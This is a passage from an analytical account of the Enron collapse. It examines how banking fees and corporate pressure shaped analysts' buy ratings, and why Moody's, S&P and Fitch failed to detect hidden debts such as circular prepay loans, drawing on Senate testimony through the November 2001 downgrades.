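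However, Olson may not have published everything he thought about Enron. The journalist who interviewed him recalled in CNN/Money (2002) that in April 2000, when Enron's shares were far more expensive, Olson thought the valuation was silly but would not say so on the record because he feared retribution from Enron's investor-relations staff.

Martin also argued that Enron was too small a client to be worth corrupting research for, because it paid only two-tenths of one percent of Merrill's investment banking fees. Levin put Enron's fees at about $43 million from 1997 to 2001, or less than $9 million a year. Merrill's investment banking revenue was about $3.7 billion in 1999, so Martin's percentage is about right. But when Furst and Tilney asked for an exception to bank policy on a loan, they had put revenue from Enron at $40 million in 1999 alone. That figure may include income other than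 banking fees, and it is still only about 1 percent of Merrill's investment banking revenue that year.

Enron's share of Merrill's total revenue is a poor measure of the temptation, though. Internal documents called Enron "the key" to the firm's Houston office. A client that matters little to the firm as a whole can still determine the career of the banker who handles it, and the complaints about Olson came from the bankers.

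### A bond analyst and a broker who advised selling

Daniel Scotto analysed bonds in New York for the French bank BNP Paribas. On 23 August 2001, nine days after Jeffrey Skilling resigned as Enron's chief executive, Scotto cut his recommendation on Enron from "buy" to "neutral" and suggested that its securities might be a "source of funds", meaning that clients should consider selling them to pay for something else. Smith reported in *Ex-Analyst at BNP Paribas Warned His Clients in August About Enron* that Scotto was blunter on a conference call, telling clients to get out because Enron's profit margins were starting to fall and it was heavily in debt. Scotto told Smith that a "sell" rating would have finished him that same day.

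A few days later, by Scotto's account, the firm told him he was demoted and then put him on 120 days of family leave at full pay. It dismissed him by letter on 5 December, three days after Enron's bankruptcy, and complained in the letter that he had not documented his reasons for staying away. If the leave began in late August, about three weeks of it remained.

BNP Paribas said that Scotto's departure was "completely unrelated to any research he wrote" and that he had never raised the issue with the firm. The downgrade and the letter are documented, but the only evidence for the motive is Scotto's word. He later sought at least $100 million from the firm, according to GlobalCapital's *Former BNP Research Head Seeks $100M From BNP Paribas*.

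The case of Chung Wu, a broker at UBS PaineWebber in Houston, is better documented. On 21 August he emailed several dozen clients, some of them Enron employees, and advised them to "take some money off the table" because Enron's finances were getting worse. Later that day the Enron executive who ran its stock option programme wrote to PaineWebber's managers, "Please handle this situation." PaineWebber fired Wu within hours of the complaint. Congressional investigators later released the emails, and a New York Times report republished as *As if stock analysts needed another bad mark* quoted them.

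*Two Investors Sue UBS PaineWebber for Fraud* reports that PaineWebber said it had fired Wu for sending unauthorised correspondence, not for what he wrote. A brokerage firm has reasons to control what its brokers tell clients, and Wu had contradicted the firm's own analyst. But Enron had objected to Wu's advice, and after the firing the branch manager emailed clients to withdraw it, according to InvestmentNews' *UBS manager who supervised whistle-blowing Enron adviser retires*. Wu's breach of the rules may have justified firing him, but it doesn't explain why the firm did it so quickly.

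Neither man was one of the fifteen share analysts, but their cases matter because share analysts who doubted Enron could see, or easily imagine, what happened to people who voiced doubts.

### How the pressure reached an analyst

Underwriting and advisory fees were the most obvious source of pressure. Enron made about 30 securities offerings in 2000 and 2001, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. It also hired advisers for 43 strategic transactions between 1997 and 2001. By Martin's count, Merrill worked on one of these, while two other firms shared 23. A company that gives out so much business and can easily move it between banks doesn't have to threaten anybody, because the banks can see who gets hired.

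Enron also expected banks to lend to it. Merrill joined a $482 million loan to an Enron-related company despite indications that Merrill would lose money, and it lost about $1.6 million. In December 1999 it put $7 million into power-generating barges off Nigeria, which let Enron report about $12 million in earnings. Martin said Merrill did this largely to build the relationship. A bank that accepts a loss on a loan to keep a client happy may well see a better share rating as a smaller concession.

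The clearest evidence of how fees affected Merrill's research comes from its internet analysts, led by Henry Blodget. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, investigated them for ten months and published their emails in April 2002. Merrill's long-term rating on InfoSpace was "buy", but internally its analysts called the company "a piece of junk". They also recommended GoTo.com, though one of them wrote that there was "nothing interesting about the company except banking fees". Another company agreed to its rating only if Merrill downgraded its main competitor to match, and Merrill did. Merrill settled with Spitzer for $100 million. The emails show that some of its analysts published opinions they did not hold, but they concern internet shares and don't show what anyone at Merrill privately thought of Enron.

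Bonuses, which often made up more than three-quarters of an analyst's pay, gave analysts a personal stake in their banks' fees. Richard Gross of Lehman told the Senate staff that his bonus depended partly on share commissions in his industry and on the help he gave the bankers. After Blodget reported that his group had worked on 52 transactions worth $115 million to Merrill, his minimum cash bonus rose from $3 million to $12 million.

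Some banks had also invested in Andrew Fastow's partnerships. Press reports put the investments at $25 million for Wachovia, $22 million for Merrill, $15 million for Credit Suisse First Boston and $10 million each for Lehman and Citigroup. Enron shares backed some of these deals, so the banks had a direct interest in a high share price. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, testified that Fastow had come close to threatening banks with the loss of Enron's business if they did not invest. The sums were small for firms of this size, and the analysts testified that they did not know their firms' positions. If so, the investments could have affected their ratings only through managers who knew of them.

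Companies could also punish an analyst by withholding access. Thomas Bowman, who ran the association that awards the chartered financial analyst qualification, told the committee that companies ignored critical analysts' questions on conference calls and did not return their phone calls. Even under Regulation FD, a company could still give favoured analysts small details that saved them time. In an SEC survey, six of nine investment banks let their analysts warn companies of upcoming rating changes, which gave the companies a chance to object before clients were told.

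Enron often used this kind of pressure. On a conference call in April 2001, Skilling called a questioner a vulgar name for complaining that Enron had released its earnings without a balance sheet. In October Lay cut off a caller whose firm was thought to be betting against the shares, and turned to friendlier questions. An Enron executive responded more gently when Carol Coale of Prudential challenged him in March. She recalled on CNN (2002) that he told her good news was coming and a downgrade would make her look bad. This was shrewd, because an analyst who downgrades a share just before it rises is publicly wrong, whatever her reasons.

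### What the wall kept from analysts

The Chinese wall between research and banking, which brokerage firms cited in their defense, did little to stop bankers from complaining about a rating, as Olson's case shows. No rule required the wall, and firms that had one built it mainly to prevent insider trading by keeping bankers' confidential information from analysts.

Citigroup's internal wall kept valuable information from Raymond Niles, the Enron analyst at its subsidiary Salomon Smith Barney. David Bushnell, a Citigroup risk manager, testified that strict internal rules hid the bank's exposures from its "public side". Citigroup had at one time lent Enron more than its own guidelines allowed, and it arranged for other investors to take on some of the risk. Bushnell said that the bank had no doubts about Enron's credit and only wanted to avoid having too much exposure to one company. Even so,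 a share analyst would have wanted to know that a bank so familiar with Enron was reducing its exposure.

In September 1999 Maureen Hendricks, a Salomon banker, had to show an internal committee that Enron was still investment grade with all its liabilities counted. Enron's reported debt was $12 billion, or 49 percent of its capital. Including the obligations described in footnotes raised the proportion to 60 percent, and including further items raised it to 65 percent. Hendricks testified that she had knowingly counted some items twice, to be as harsh as possible, and had still found Enron sound. An analyst could have done much of this work from the footnotes, but Salomon, where Niles worked, had already done it.

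A more damaging Citigroup memo, dated 24 January 2001, reviewed the bank's investment in LJM2, one of Fastow's partnerships. It recorded its managers' argument that "Enron would make the Fund whole should it suffer losses". This is very close to the unwritten promise that Niles and two other analysts told the Senate would have changed their view of Enron. The memo does not prove that Enron had made the promise, since the managers wanted Citigroup's money and had reason to reassure the bank. But someone at Citigroup had this clue nine months before the public did, and Niles kept recommending the shares until 26 October.

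J.P. Morgan's analyst, Anatol Feygin, was in a similar position, as he was one of the equity analysts from whom Enron was hiding debt. Levin quoted an email in which a banker at Chase, which later became part of J.P. Morgan Chase, wrote that Enron loved certain transactions because they hid debt from equity analysts.

Bankers could tell the research department that a rating was losing them business, but the wall between banking and research barred them from sharing what they had learned about Enron's debts. This supports the analysts' claim that they were deceived, but weakens their employers' claim that the research was independent.

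### Studies of analyst bias

Investigators went looking for cases like Merrill's emails and Enron's complaints, but statistical studies can show whether the same thing happened more widely. The Senate staff cited a 1999 study by Roni Michaely and Kent Womack, which compared analysts' recommendations on companies that had recently gone public. Analysts whose own banks had handled the offering were more optimistic and less accurate than analysts at other firms. The staff didn't give the sample size or the size of the difference, so their summary shows only the direction of the bias. Unlike the companies in the study, Enron was also an established company that analysts had followed for years.

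Such a difference does not prove that fees change analysts' opinions, because companies may hire banks whose analysts already like them. If six of ten banks' analysts honestly like a company, it will probably hire one of those six banks. If the shares then do badly, that bank's analyst will look biased in the statistics even though nobody pressured him. In 1998 Enron chose only banks whose analysts rated it a "buy", as one would expect if companies pick banks this way.

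When Enron complained, Merrill's analyst did not change his rating, and the firm got a new analyst, Eassey. Eassey may have been sincere about Enron. If banks prefer to hire and promote people who like their clients, their research will lean towards "buy" even when every analyst writes what he believes. This kind of bias is a more plausible explanation than widespread lying, and it is harder to prevent because a rule against insincere opinions would not address it.

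According to the Senate staff's summary, the economists Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik found that optimistic analysts were much more likely to be promoted, and that optimism mattered more than accuracy. The staff gave no figures. An analyst who sees optimistic colleagues promoted has a reason to be optimistic even if no banker tells him to be.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, told another Senate committee about a survey in which 61 percent of analysts reported retaliation for negative research, such as threats of dismissal or pay cuts. The number is remarkable, but analysts with a grievance may have been keener to answer, and a threat is much less serious than a lost salary. The survey also can't show how many analysts gave in. Olson would have had good reason to report retaliation, but he never raised his rating while he was at Merrill.

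### "Buy" ratings at firms with little to gain

If banking fees explain the "buy" ratings on Enron, firms without such fees should have been more sceptical. Three of the fifteen firms are suited to a rough test of this. Bernstein was known for research rather than underwriting, Fulcrum Partners was far smaller than the Wall Street banks, and Sanders Morris was a boutique firm in Houston. The test is rough because the Senate staff did not set out what business, if any, each firm did with Enron.

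All three firms rated Enron a buy or strong buy on 17 October 2001, as did the other twelve. If any of the three had no banking business with Enron, its rating must have had another cause.

The result for Sanders Morris is especially surprising, because Olson was by then its director of research. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why John Olson Wasn't Bullish on Enron* portrayed him as someone who refused to follow other analysts. In June 2001 he had told a magazine that Enron was "not very forthcoming about how they make their money". Yet his firm was on the list of fifteen. Its rating may still have been the "accumulate" with which Olson started in 1998, if Thomson Financial counted that as a buy. Or it may have been one of the two raised to "buy" after early August, when the shares had become much cheaper. In either case, a firm whose research director distrusted Enron's accounts rated its shares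 a buy, so a "buy" rating doesn't show that the analyst admired the company or wanted its business.

Conflicts of interest might better explain why some firms kept recommending Enron for so long. Lehman, J.P. Morgan and Credit Suisse First Boston all did business with Enron, and all still rated it some form of "buy" on 28 November. But Lehman's rating was frozen, and Citigroup, with at least as much at stake, had cut its own to neutral a month earlier. Martin claimed that Merrill was among the first to downgrade Enron in 2001, although it must have been at "buy" on 17 October like everyone else. The pattern is weak evidence because it covers so few firms.

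Enron used banking fees to put pressure on analysts, but it also pressured analysts at firms that earned nothing from it. When Lay saw Olson's comment in the magazine, he scrawled a complaint in the margin and sent it to Olson's boss, Donald Sanders. It said Olson "has been wrong about Enron for over 10 years and he is still wrong", according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Consistently Right About Enron*.

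## What Enron told the rating agencies and what they did not ask

An exemption from Regulation FD allowed Enron to answer the rating agencies' questions in private but did not require it to, so each agency set its own terms. At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing of 20 March 2002, Ronald Barone, who managed S&P's work on Enron, said that its rating letter called for full, timely and accurate information, though he was not sure whether companies signed it. Fitch relied on a similar assurance without a signature. Moody's rated a company only if it was satisfied with the information, but it did not specify what the company had to supply. Under these terms, the agencies received little information that was not already public.

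### The "kitchen sink" presentations

Enron began a concerted campaign for a higher rating in the autumn of 1999, according to *Testimony of John Diaz* (Diaz, 2002). Moody's responded by asking for figures showing Enron's debts and whether its cash flow would last. S&P wanted a full account of its off-balance-sheet partnerships. Enron answered with presentations that it called its "kitchen sink" analysis because they supposedly included everything. S&P gave the committee two of them, from October 1999 and January 2000. Enron claimed that they covered all of its off-balance-sheet affiliates' non-recourse debt, which lenders could collect only from the affiliates.

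Both agencies later discovered large gaps. Barone said the presentations did not mention Chewco, LJM1, LJM2 or the Raptors, and Diaz named Rawhide, Braveheart and the Raptors. The presentations probably can't be faulted for omitting the Raptors, because Enron's accounts describe what seem to be the same entities as newly formed in 2000, after the October 1999 list. But S&P also asked Enron for updates, and those requests "were not met in any meaningful way", according to domain-b's *Enron committed deceit on us* (2002).

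On 23 March 2000, after reviewing what Enron had sent, Moody's raised the company's rating from Baa2 to Baa1, the equivalent of the BBB+ it already had from S&P and Fitch. Enron's campaign had gained it one notch, but no agency ever rated it higher than that. Diaz told the senators that scepticism about companies' claims had kept Moody's rating of Enron low. That is hard to reconcile with the upgrade, which Moody's based on Enron's own list.

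Fitch received a presentation too. Its lead analyst, Ralph Pellecchia, testified that the debts and guarantees in it matched what Enron had published, so "there wasn't any real additional information". In *Statement of Ralph G. Pellecchia*, Pellecchia (2002) told the committee that Fitch had kept Enron at BBB+ since 1993, even though Enron's mix of businesses had changed significantly in that time.

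Over the years, S&P counted between $2 billion and $4 billion of Enron's leases, guarantees and similar obligations as debt, although Enron did not. This was a substantial correction to Enron's reported debt, which was $12 billion in September 1999. Barone said that Enron's aggressive use of complicated financing was one reason S&P rated it no higher than BBB+. However, S&P could adjust only for the obligations it knew about. According to Barone, Enron had disguised some loans as hedges, which are trades meant to reduce risk. He put these loans at almost $4 billion, about as much as S&P's largest adjustment.

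S&P had private information that Enron might have to repay investors in two trusts, Osprey and Marlin, if its share price and credit rating both fell far enough. Osprey alone could cost Enron $2.4 billion. Senator Carl Levin complained that ordinary shareholders had not known this. Barone answered that the deals were private and that S&P would have breached confidentiality by disclosing them. An agency could use such information in its rating, but investors saw only the letter grade.

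### Note 16 and the proxy statement

Enron described its dealings with Andrew Fastow's partnerships in note 16 to its accounts for 2000, without naming him or them. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs reprinted the note in full, and a patient reader can follow the main transaction:

- Enron did business with partnerships that "a senior officer of Enron" controlled. Its managers believed the terms were reasonable compared with what outsiders would have offered.
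- In 2000 it put assets worth about $1.2 billion into new entities. The assets included 3.7 million of its own shares, the right to receive up to 18 million more, and $150 million of its own IOUs. In return it received mainly $1.2 billion of the entities' IOUs.
- Enron then made derivative contracts with the entities, covering about $2.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on some of its investments.
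- It recorded about $500 million of revenue from these contracts, which offset falls in the value of the investments and some trading positions.

Suppose one of the investments lost $60 million. The entity would then owe Enron $60 million, and Enron's accounts would show no loss. But much of the entity's assets consisted of Enron's own shares and IOUs, and it lent its $172.6 million in cash back to Enron. The entity's ability to pay therefore depended on the value of Enron's shares, so the protection was likely to fail just when Enron needed it.

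Few readers could have worked all this out, and Diaz still called the note "very obtuse" a year later. But any reader could learn from the note that an Enron officer was on the other side of very large deals with Enron, and that Enron's own shares supported those deals.

None of the agencies followed up on the note. Moody's and Fitch told the Senate staff that they had not understood precisely what it referred to. They cared only about how the deals affected cash flow, which they believed Enron had disclosed elsewhere. The S&P analysts assumed, without checking, that the note described Osprey, Marlin and a related entity called Whitewing, which they knew because S&P had rated some of the debt involved. The staff thought it unclear whether the wording fitted that assumption, but one sentence in the note seems to rule out Whitewing. It describes a trust in which "the Related Party and Whitewing"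 both held interests, so the related party must have been another party.

In the proxy statement it filed on 27 March 2001, Enron named LJM2, described numerous transactions with it and identified Fastow as its general partner. The S&P analysts did not read the proxy statement, although companies incorporate it into their annual report by reference. They told the staff they did not know how its account of related-party deals might differ from the one in the annual report. If they had compared the proxy statement with the "kitchen sink" lists, they would have found a partnership that Enron had never mentioned to them and learned which executive to ask about it.

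Pellecchia said that Enron had presented the LJM transactions to Fitch as a way to pass risk to sophisticated investors. Fitch had also rated notes from a pool of loans that an Enron subsidiary sold in 1999. According to Levin, who was citing the Powers Report, no outsider would buy the lowest-rated notes, so LJM2 bought about $20 million of them. An Enron employee had said that one investor was promised his money back if the notes defaulted. Pellecchia did not know whether Enron had guaranteed the notes, because he analysed companies and his colleagues rated such deals. The two groups of analysts each saw part of Enron's relationship with LJM2.

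### Questions that Enron left unanswered

To judge Enron's ability to repay its debts, the agencies needed to know how much its trading business earned. Enron published only a combined figure for its wholesale division, which also held other businesses and investments. Pamela Stumpp, Moody's chief credit officer, told the staff that this kind of breakdown was "fundamental" to credit analysis. When the agencies asked for it, Enron said it did not have that much detail, and they accepted the answer.

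The analysts should not have accepted this answer. A lender should worry if a company does not know what its most profitable business earns, because it cannot manage that business, or if it knows but will not say, because it may have something to hide. The analysts also knew how little they understood. When *Fortune* asked in March 2001 how Enron made its money, Todd Shipman of S&P replied, "If you figure it out, let me know." Pellecchia replied, "Do you have a year?" He later told the senators that this was a glib way of saying that Enron was large and complex.

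In early October 2001, nearly two weeks before the public found out, Enron's assistant treasurer, Tim DeSpain, told Moody's and S&P that the company would write off about $1 billion and reduce shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. He called the equity reduction an accounting adjustment. Moody's had reason to be suspicious, because it had asked about write-downs after Jeffrey Skilling resigned in August, and Enron had assured it that none were coming.

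The Senate staff concluded that neither agency had made any effort to find out why so much equity had disappeared, which seems too harsh on Moody's. Diaz testified that its analysts were "scratching our heads" over the accounting, that Enron made a rough attempt to explain the hedges behind it, and that Moody's was not satisfied and put the rating under review. But when Kenneth Lay telephoned both agencies around 12 October to reassure them, neither asked him about the missing equity. After the announcement, Moody's concentrated on whether Enron had enough cash. An analyst who had worked through note 16 would have known to ask first about the hedges that depended on Enron's own shares.

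All three agencies told the staff that they could withdraw a rating if a company did not provide enough information. None of them mentioned the possibility to Enron when it refused to supply the trading figures. Barone said at the hearing that S&P would have withdrawn the rating if it had known in 2001 what it knew in 2002.

Withdrawing Enron's rating might have destroyed the company. Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Cornell, compared the situation to a game of chicken, in which a company whose contracts contain rating triggers dares the agency to cause its collapse. This explains why an agency might hesitate in the autumn of 2001, when Enron was already in trouble. It is much less convincing for early 2000, when Enron's shares were rising and it was asking for an upgrade. Moody's could have refused to consider the upgrade until it had the trading figures, without threatening to withdraw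 the existing rating.

Glenn Reynolds, who ran the independent credit research firm CreditSights, told the committee he was "hard pressed to recall" another case in which the agencies had so much leverage and used it so ineffectively. His firm also sold opinions on companies' debts, so he had something to gain from criticising the agencies. Still, he offered a fairly generous explanation, which was that they might simply be used to working within the limits of a confidential relationship.

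### How a loan became a trade

Enron's largest hidden debts were in its trading books, in deals called prepays. In an ordinary prepay, a customer pays today for gas that the supplier will deliver later. This is a normal way to do business, and the supplier really does owe gas. Enron's prepays were circular. A simplified example, with invented figures, shows how they worked:

1. A bank gives $100 million to an offshore company that it controls.
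2. The offshore company pays Enron the $100 million for gas to be delivered in a year, which it has agreed to pass on to the bank.
3. Enron agrees to buy the same amount of gas from the bank in a year, for $107 million.
4. A year later the gas passes from Enron to the offshore company, then to the bank and back to Enron. Enron pays the bank $107 million.

The gas ends up where it started, so no one gains or loses when its price changes. Enron received $100 million and paid back $107 million a year later, which is a loan at 7 percent interest.

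The accounts, however, depend on how Enron reports the deal. If it reports a loan, its debt rises by $100 million and the cash counts as borrowed money. If it reports a trade, the $100 million looks like cash from the trading business, and the obligation to deliver gas appears among its trading positions instead of its debts. Reporting a trade adds nothing to profit in this example, but it makes Enron's cash generation look stronger relative to its debt, which was the comparison that mattered most to the agencies.

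Suppose the company already has $1 billion of debt and generates $200 million of cash a year:

| | Cash from operations | Reported debt | Cash as a share of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | $200 million | $1,000 million | 20% |
| Reported as a loan | $200 million | $1,100 million | 18% |
| Reported as a trade | $300 million | $1,000 million | 30% |

Borrowing makes the company look better able to repay its debts, when it should look slightly less able. The effect reverses a year later, because the $107 million then counts as cash flowing out of the trading business. To keep looking better able to repay, the company needs another, larger prepay.

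According to an opening statement for the U.S. Senate hearing of 23 July 2002, the offshore companies in Enron's deals included Mahonia and Delta Energy, which had no employees. J.P. Morgan Chase and Citigroup had helped Enron keep $8 billion off its balance sheet, according to another U.S. Senate statement. Barone had given a figure of almost $4 billion in March. The larger figure may include deals that Enron had already repaid.

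Senator Susan Collins told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Enron's prepays were "sham transactions". William Harrison, J.P. Morgan Chase's chief executive, denied that the bank had knowingly helped Enron misrepresent its finances (CNN/Money, *J.P. Morgan defends Enron role*, 2002).

Moody's and S&P testified at the July hearing that they had not known the extent and nature of the prepays, which would have significantly affected Enron's ratings. But the Senate staff had already established that S&P never asked Enron the obvious question of which derivatives worked like loans. Barone and Shipman admitted this, and could not remember whether they had consulted any of S&P's own derivatives experts.

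### "This was a fraud problem"

The agencies' main defence was that Enron had lied to them. Barone accused it of "direct and deliberate misrepresentations", in a statement quoted in Investment Executive's *Standard & Poor's defends Enron rating*. When Senator Jim Bunning pressed him, he said, "This was a fraud problem", not a ratings problem. He told Joseph Lieberman that S&P relied on audited accounts and that its analysts were "not forensic accountants" and had no subpoena power. He also argued that companies have good reason to be honest with a rating agency, since they lose the market's confidence if the truth comes out later.

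Diaz similarly argued that Moody's had no power to investigate, and that its methods had worked well for a century because most companies deal in good faith. He said Enron was an anomaly, with executives who were refusing to testify and auditors who faced an indictment for shredding documents. He also said that Dynegy and the banks had not known how bad Enron's condition was, although some of the banks knew more than he suggested. Steven Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, supported the agencies, saying that a rating is only as reliable as the information behind it and does not cover the risk of fraud.

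The agencies also disputed the charge that they had asked too little. "We did ask", a rating executive said in CFO's *Credit Watch* (2003), explaining that his agency had finally demanded a list of Enron's off-balance-sheet vehicles and their risks. He called the document it received "woefully inadequate". Either the agency recognized this at the time and should have asked for more, or it recognized this only after the bankruptcy because it had not examined the list closely enough.

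The Senate staff did not dispute that Enron had deceived the agencies, but said the analysts had not done the work that would have made deception difficult. The analysts had not read every major filing, had accepted answers they did not understand, and had left the accounting to the auditors. The staff pointed out that accounts can follow every accounting rule and still leave out what a lender most needs to know. Moody's and S&P said they had not wanted to judge the allegations about Fastow's partnerships before the facts were known, but their analysts could have asked for the facts without judging anyone.

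The staff also had a good answer to the agencies' record. If, say, 99 companies in 100 report honestly, an analyst who never checks anything will still have reliable figures for 99 of them, and the agency's default statistics will look excellent. The record therefore shows that ratings work well when the accounts are true, but it is little evidence of how hard the agencies look for false ones.

Barone's argument about incentives is the weakest part of the defence. Senator Fred Thompson observed that executives may prefer to minimise bad news and hope that things improve. An executive who expects the company to recover has good reason to hide a bad quarter from the agency, and one who is already committing fraud risks more by telling the truth than by being caught later.

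### What better questions could have found

Diaz conceded to Thompson that Moody's "could have dug more" into note 16. How much that would have helped depends on which part of Enron's finances it was digging into:

| Subject | What a diligent analyst could have learned | What Enron could still have hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fastow's partnerships | Fastow's role and the use of Enron's shares to support the hedges | Unwritten promises to cover the partnerships' losses |
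| Trading profits | The breakdown, or a refusal that justified withdrawing the rating | Over-optimistic values for long contracts |
| Prepays | That Enron had large derivative deals with banks, and perhaps their size | The circular arrangement that made them loans |
| Credit from trading partners | How much each partner could demand if it lost confidence | Little, if the agency checked with the partners |

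The agencies' complaint that they lacked subpoena power is most persuasive for the prepays. Enron had already given S&P an incomplete list that it presented as complete, and had falsely assured Moody's that no write-downs were coming, so it might well have lied about these deals too. According to *Testimony of Robert Roach* (2002), the Senate subcommittee's staff needed seven months, over a million pages of documents and dozens of interviews to investigate the banks' role. No agency could have done that for one of the thousands of companies it rated.

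The question in the last row of the table comes from Reynolds, and an analyst could have asked it without suspecting fraud. He said that any analyst of brokerage firms would routinely ask how much credit trading partners had given a company and could withdraw, but that analysts of utilities did so less often. "Debt hurts you. Lack of liquidity kills you," he said, and he thought the loss of that credit finally killed Enron.

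Diaz and Pellecchia both testified that their agencies would have rated Enron lower well before 2001 if they had known the truth. They meant everything that had come out by March 2002, including facts that questions were unlikely to uncover. It is less clear how much closer reading and tougher questions would have changed the rating. When Maureen Hendricks at Salomon added Enron's footnoted obligations to its debt in 1999, she still considered the company investment grade. An agency that did the same might have agreed with her, or lowered the rating by a notch.

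Fastow's conflict of interest cast doubt on the figures themselves. An S&P analyst who read the proxy statement when it came out would have had more than six months to ask Enron about LJM2 before the *Wall Street Journal* reported on it.

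## The downgrades of October and November 2001

All three agencies cut Enron's debt to junk on the same day, six weeks after the *Wall Street Journal*'s first article on Andrew Fastow's partnerships. Until then they had lowered its ratings one or two notches at a time, and by 9 November all three rated it at the lowest grade above junk. The table below shows the downgrades from BBB+ (Baa1 at Moody's) and the warnings between them. It combines the chronology that the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs compiled with the testimony of Diaz for Moody's and Pellecchia for Fitch.

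| Date (2001) | Agency | Action | Reason or comment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Moody's | Baa1, on review for a downgrade | Doubts about the accounting; a possible crisis of confidence |
| 25 October | S&P | BBB+, outlook lowered to negative | Enron was using up its bank credit lines (the Senate staff's explanation) |
| 25 October | Fitch | BBB+, on watch for a downgrade | Lost confidence could cut Enron off from funding |
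| 29 October | Moody's | Baa1 to Baa2 | Shrinking access to cash; the fall in shareholders' equity |
| 1 November | S&P | BBB+ to BBB | Enron still had enough cash for "the current period of uncertainty" |
| 5 November | Fitch | BBB+ to BBB- | Eroding investor confidence; uncertainty from the SEC investigation |
| 9 November | Moody's | Baa2 to Baa3 | Shrinking investor confidence; new equity would steady the company |
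| 9 November | S&P | BBB to BBB- | Still investment grade only because of the Dynegy merger |
| 9 November | Fitch | BBB-, watch changed from negative to "evolving" | A financially sound buyer, though the merger might fail |
| 20 November | S&P | BBB- reaffirmed | Enron could handle the newly disclosed $690 million debt |
| 28 November | Moody's | Baa3 to B2 | Cash drain from trading; debts falling due; more secured debt ahead of the bonds |
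| 28 November | S&P | BBB- to B- | The merger was unlikely to happen |
| 28 November | Fitch | BBB- to CC | No revised merger and no further secured loans; default probable |

Most of these reasons concern cash and confidence. Moody's press release of 29 October did not mention the SEC's inquiry or the allegations behind it. On 5 November, three days before Enron disclosed the restatement, Fitch still credited Enron's main businesses with "strong, predictable performance". The Senate staff criticised the agencies for treating a possible fraud as a short-term shortage of cash. The agencies were right that a trading company can fail within weeks once others lose confidence in it, but Enron's chance of regaining that confidence depended largely on whether its accounts were true.

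Even the last ratings from Moody's and S&P were generous. Their respective grades, B2 and B-, were for borrowers that were vulnerable but could still pay, and Enron filed for bankruptcy four days after receiving them. Only Fitch chose a grade that meant default was probable.

### Assurances that no surprises remained

On 29 October, the day Moody's first cut Enron's rating, Todd Shipman of S&P appeared on the CNN Financial News Network. He said Enron's ability to keep "something like the rating they're at today" was excellent in the long term, and he called the off-balance-sheet partnerships "something that's really in the past". S&P had lowered its outlook on Enron on 25 October, and it cut the rating on 1 November.

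On 2 November, S&P held a conference call that anyone could join. Shipman's supervisor, Ronald Barone, told the callers that S&P had "a great deal of confidence" that Enron had nothing further to reveal, and Shipman said S&P knew of the company's obligations. Barone said people would need a little more time to feel fully comfortable, but he thought another discovery was unlikely. The next day's *Houston Chronicle* ran the headline "S&P: 'No More Surprises For Enron'". Enron disclosed the restatement on 8 November, and on 19 November it disclosed a demand for $690 million that S&P had not known about.

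At the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing in March 2002, Barone said his confidence had come from Greg Whalley, Enron's new president, and Jeffrey McMahon, its new chief financial officer. They had told him they had searched everything they could find, had found Fastow's partnerships and would be surprised to find more. But Barone also confirmed that Enron's officials had said they did not know what else there was to find, and the investigation for Enron's board was not finished. Two new executives in the middle of a search could reasonably say they expected no more bad news, but Barone presented their expectation as S&P's own confidence to an audience that believed S&P had seen figures nobody else had.

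Senator Fred Thompson asked whether raters should comment on companies' prospects, since a television interviewer can push an analyst into sounding like a promoter. Ralph Pellecchia defended the practice, at least for written comments, because they can carry a warning that a letter grade can't. Fitch had given such a warning on 9 November, when it wrote that it expected to cut Enron to a "highly speculative grade" if the merger failed. S&P could not point Senate staff to any policy on how its analysts should behave in the media.

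### How Moody's almost cut Enron to junk on 8 November

Moody's came within hours of announcing a junk rating for Enron almost three weeks before it did so. The fullest account is the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Enron's Credit Rating* (2003), which its staff based mainly on interviews with the participants a year after the events.

On 5 or 6 November, McMahon and his counterpart at Dynegy privately told Moody's about the merger they were negotiating. Debra Perry, Moody's senior managing director for corporate finance, left the meeting thinking that the combined company could just about be investment grade. Moody's believed that Enron could not keep its rating without the merger, but Perry and her colleagues worried that Dynegy could cancel too easily. The agreement's "material adverse change" clauses let a party withdraw if specified things went wrong, including a fall in Enron's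 credit rating.

On the evening of 7 November, a Moody's credit committee decided to cut Enron from Baa2 to Ba2, two notches into junk. At about eight the next morning, the agency's Enron analyst, Stephen Moore, telephoned McMahon to say that the press release would go out that day. Enron postponed the merger announcement it had planned for the same day. McMahon called Perry and told her that Enron might receive up to $1 billion in new equity. She said Enron could appeal only if it did so immediately and with significant new information, and she held back the press release.

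Enron's banks then took over the negotiation, and Whalley later described Enron as a "bystander". Before nine o'clock, J.P. Morgan Chase's chief executive, William Harrison, and its vice chairman, James Lee, called Perry to ask for a meeting. Michael Carpenter, who ran Citigroup's corporate and investment bank, warned Moody's chief executive, John Rutherfurd, that a downgrade could endanger the merger and that trouble at Enron could disrupt the energy markets. Rutherfurd replied that he did not handle ratings. If the government was worried about the markets, he said, it could organise a rescue, as it had for the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Executives of ChevronTexaco, which owned about a quarter of Dynegy, also called Perry to support the merger but offered no more money.

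The bankers met Moody's at J.P. Morgan Chase at one o'clock, without Enron. Perry said she had never attended a meeting about a rating with a company's banks but not the company itself. Before the meeting, Harrison took her aside and warned her that Enron's collapse could disrupt energy and financial markets. He mentioned that he had discussed Enron with William McDonough, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Perry told him that such risks were the government's problem, much as Rutherfurd had told Carpenter.

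Over about three hours, Moody's went through a long list of questions and got much of what it wanted. J.P. Morgan Chase said it would put another $250 million into Enron. Carpenter, who first heard the idea when he arrived, said Citigroup would consider a similar sum if it made commercial sense. Dynegy soon agreed to remove the clauses that worried Moody's and to make it harder to withdraw from the merger because of lawsuits. The credit committee met again that evening and decided the parties were now committed enough to the deal. On 9 November Moody's lowered Enron's rating by one notch instead of three.

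Diaz told the senators that the changes included $500 million of equity from the banks. According to Perry and Carpenter, the banks promised only half of that at the meeting. Unless Citigroup committed to the other half later that day, Moody's treated a possible investment as a firm one.

Moody's also cut Enron's short-term rating to "Not Prime", its lowest. Diaz explained that Enron's debt was not investment grade in the short term but might be over the longer term. This fairly described a company waiting for rescue, but the quality of Enron's long-term bonds also depended on whether the company survived the short term.

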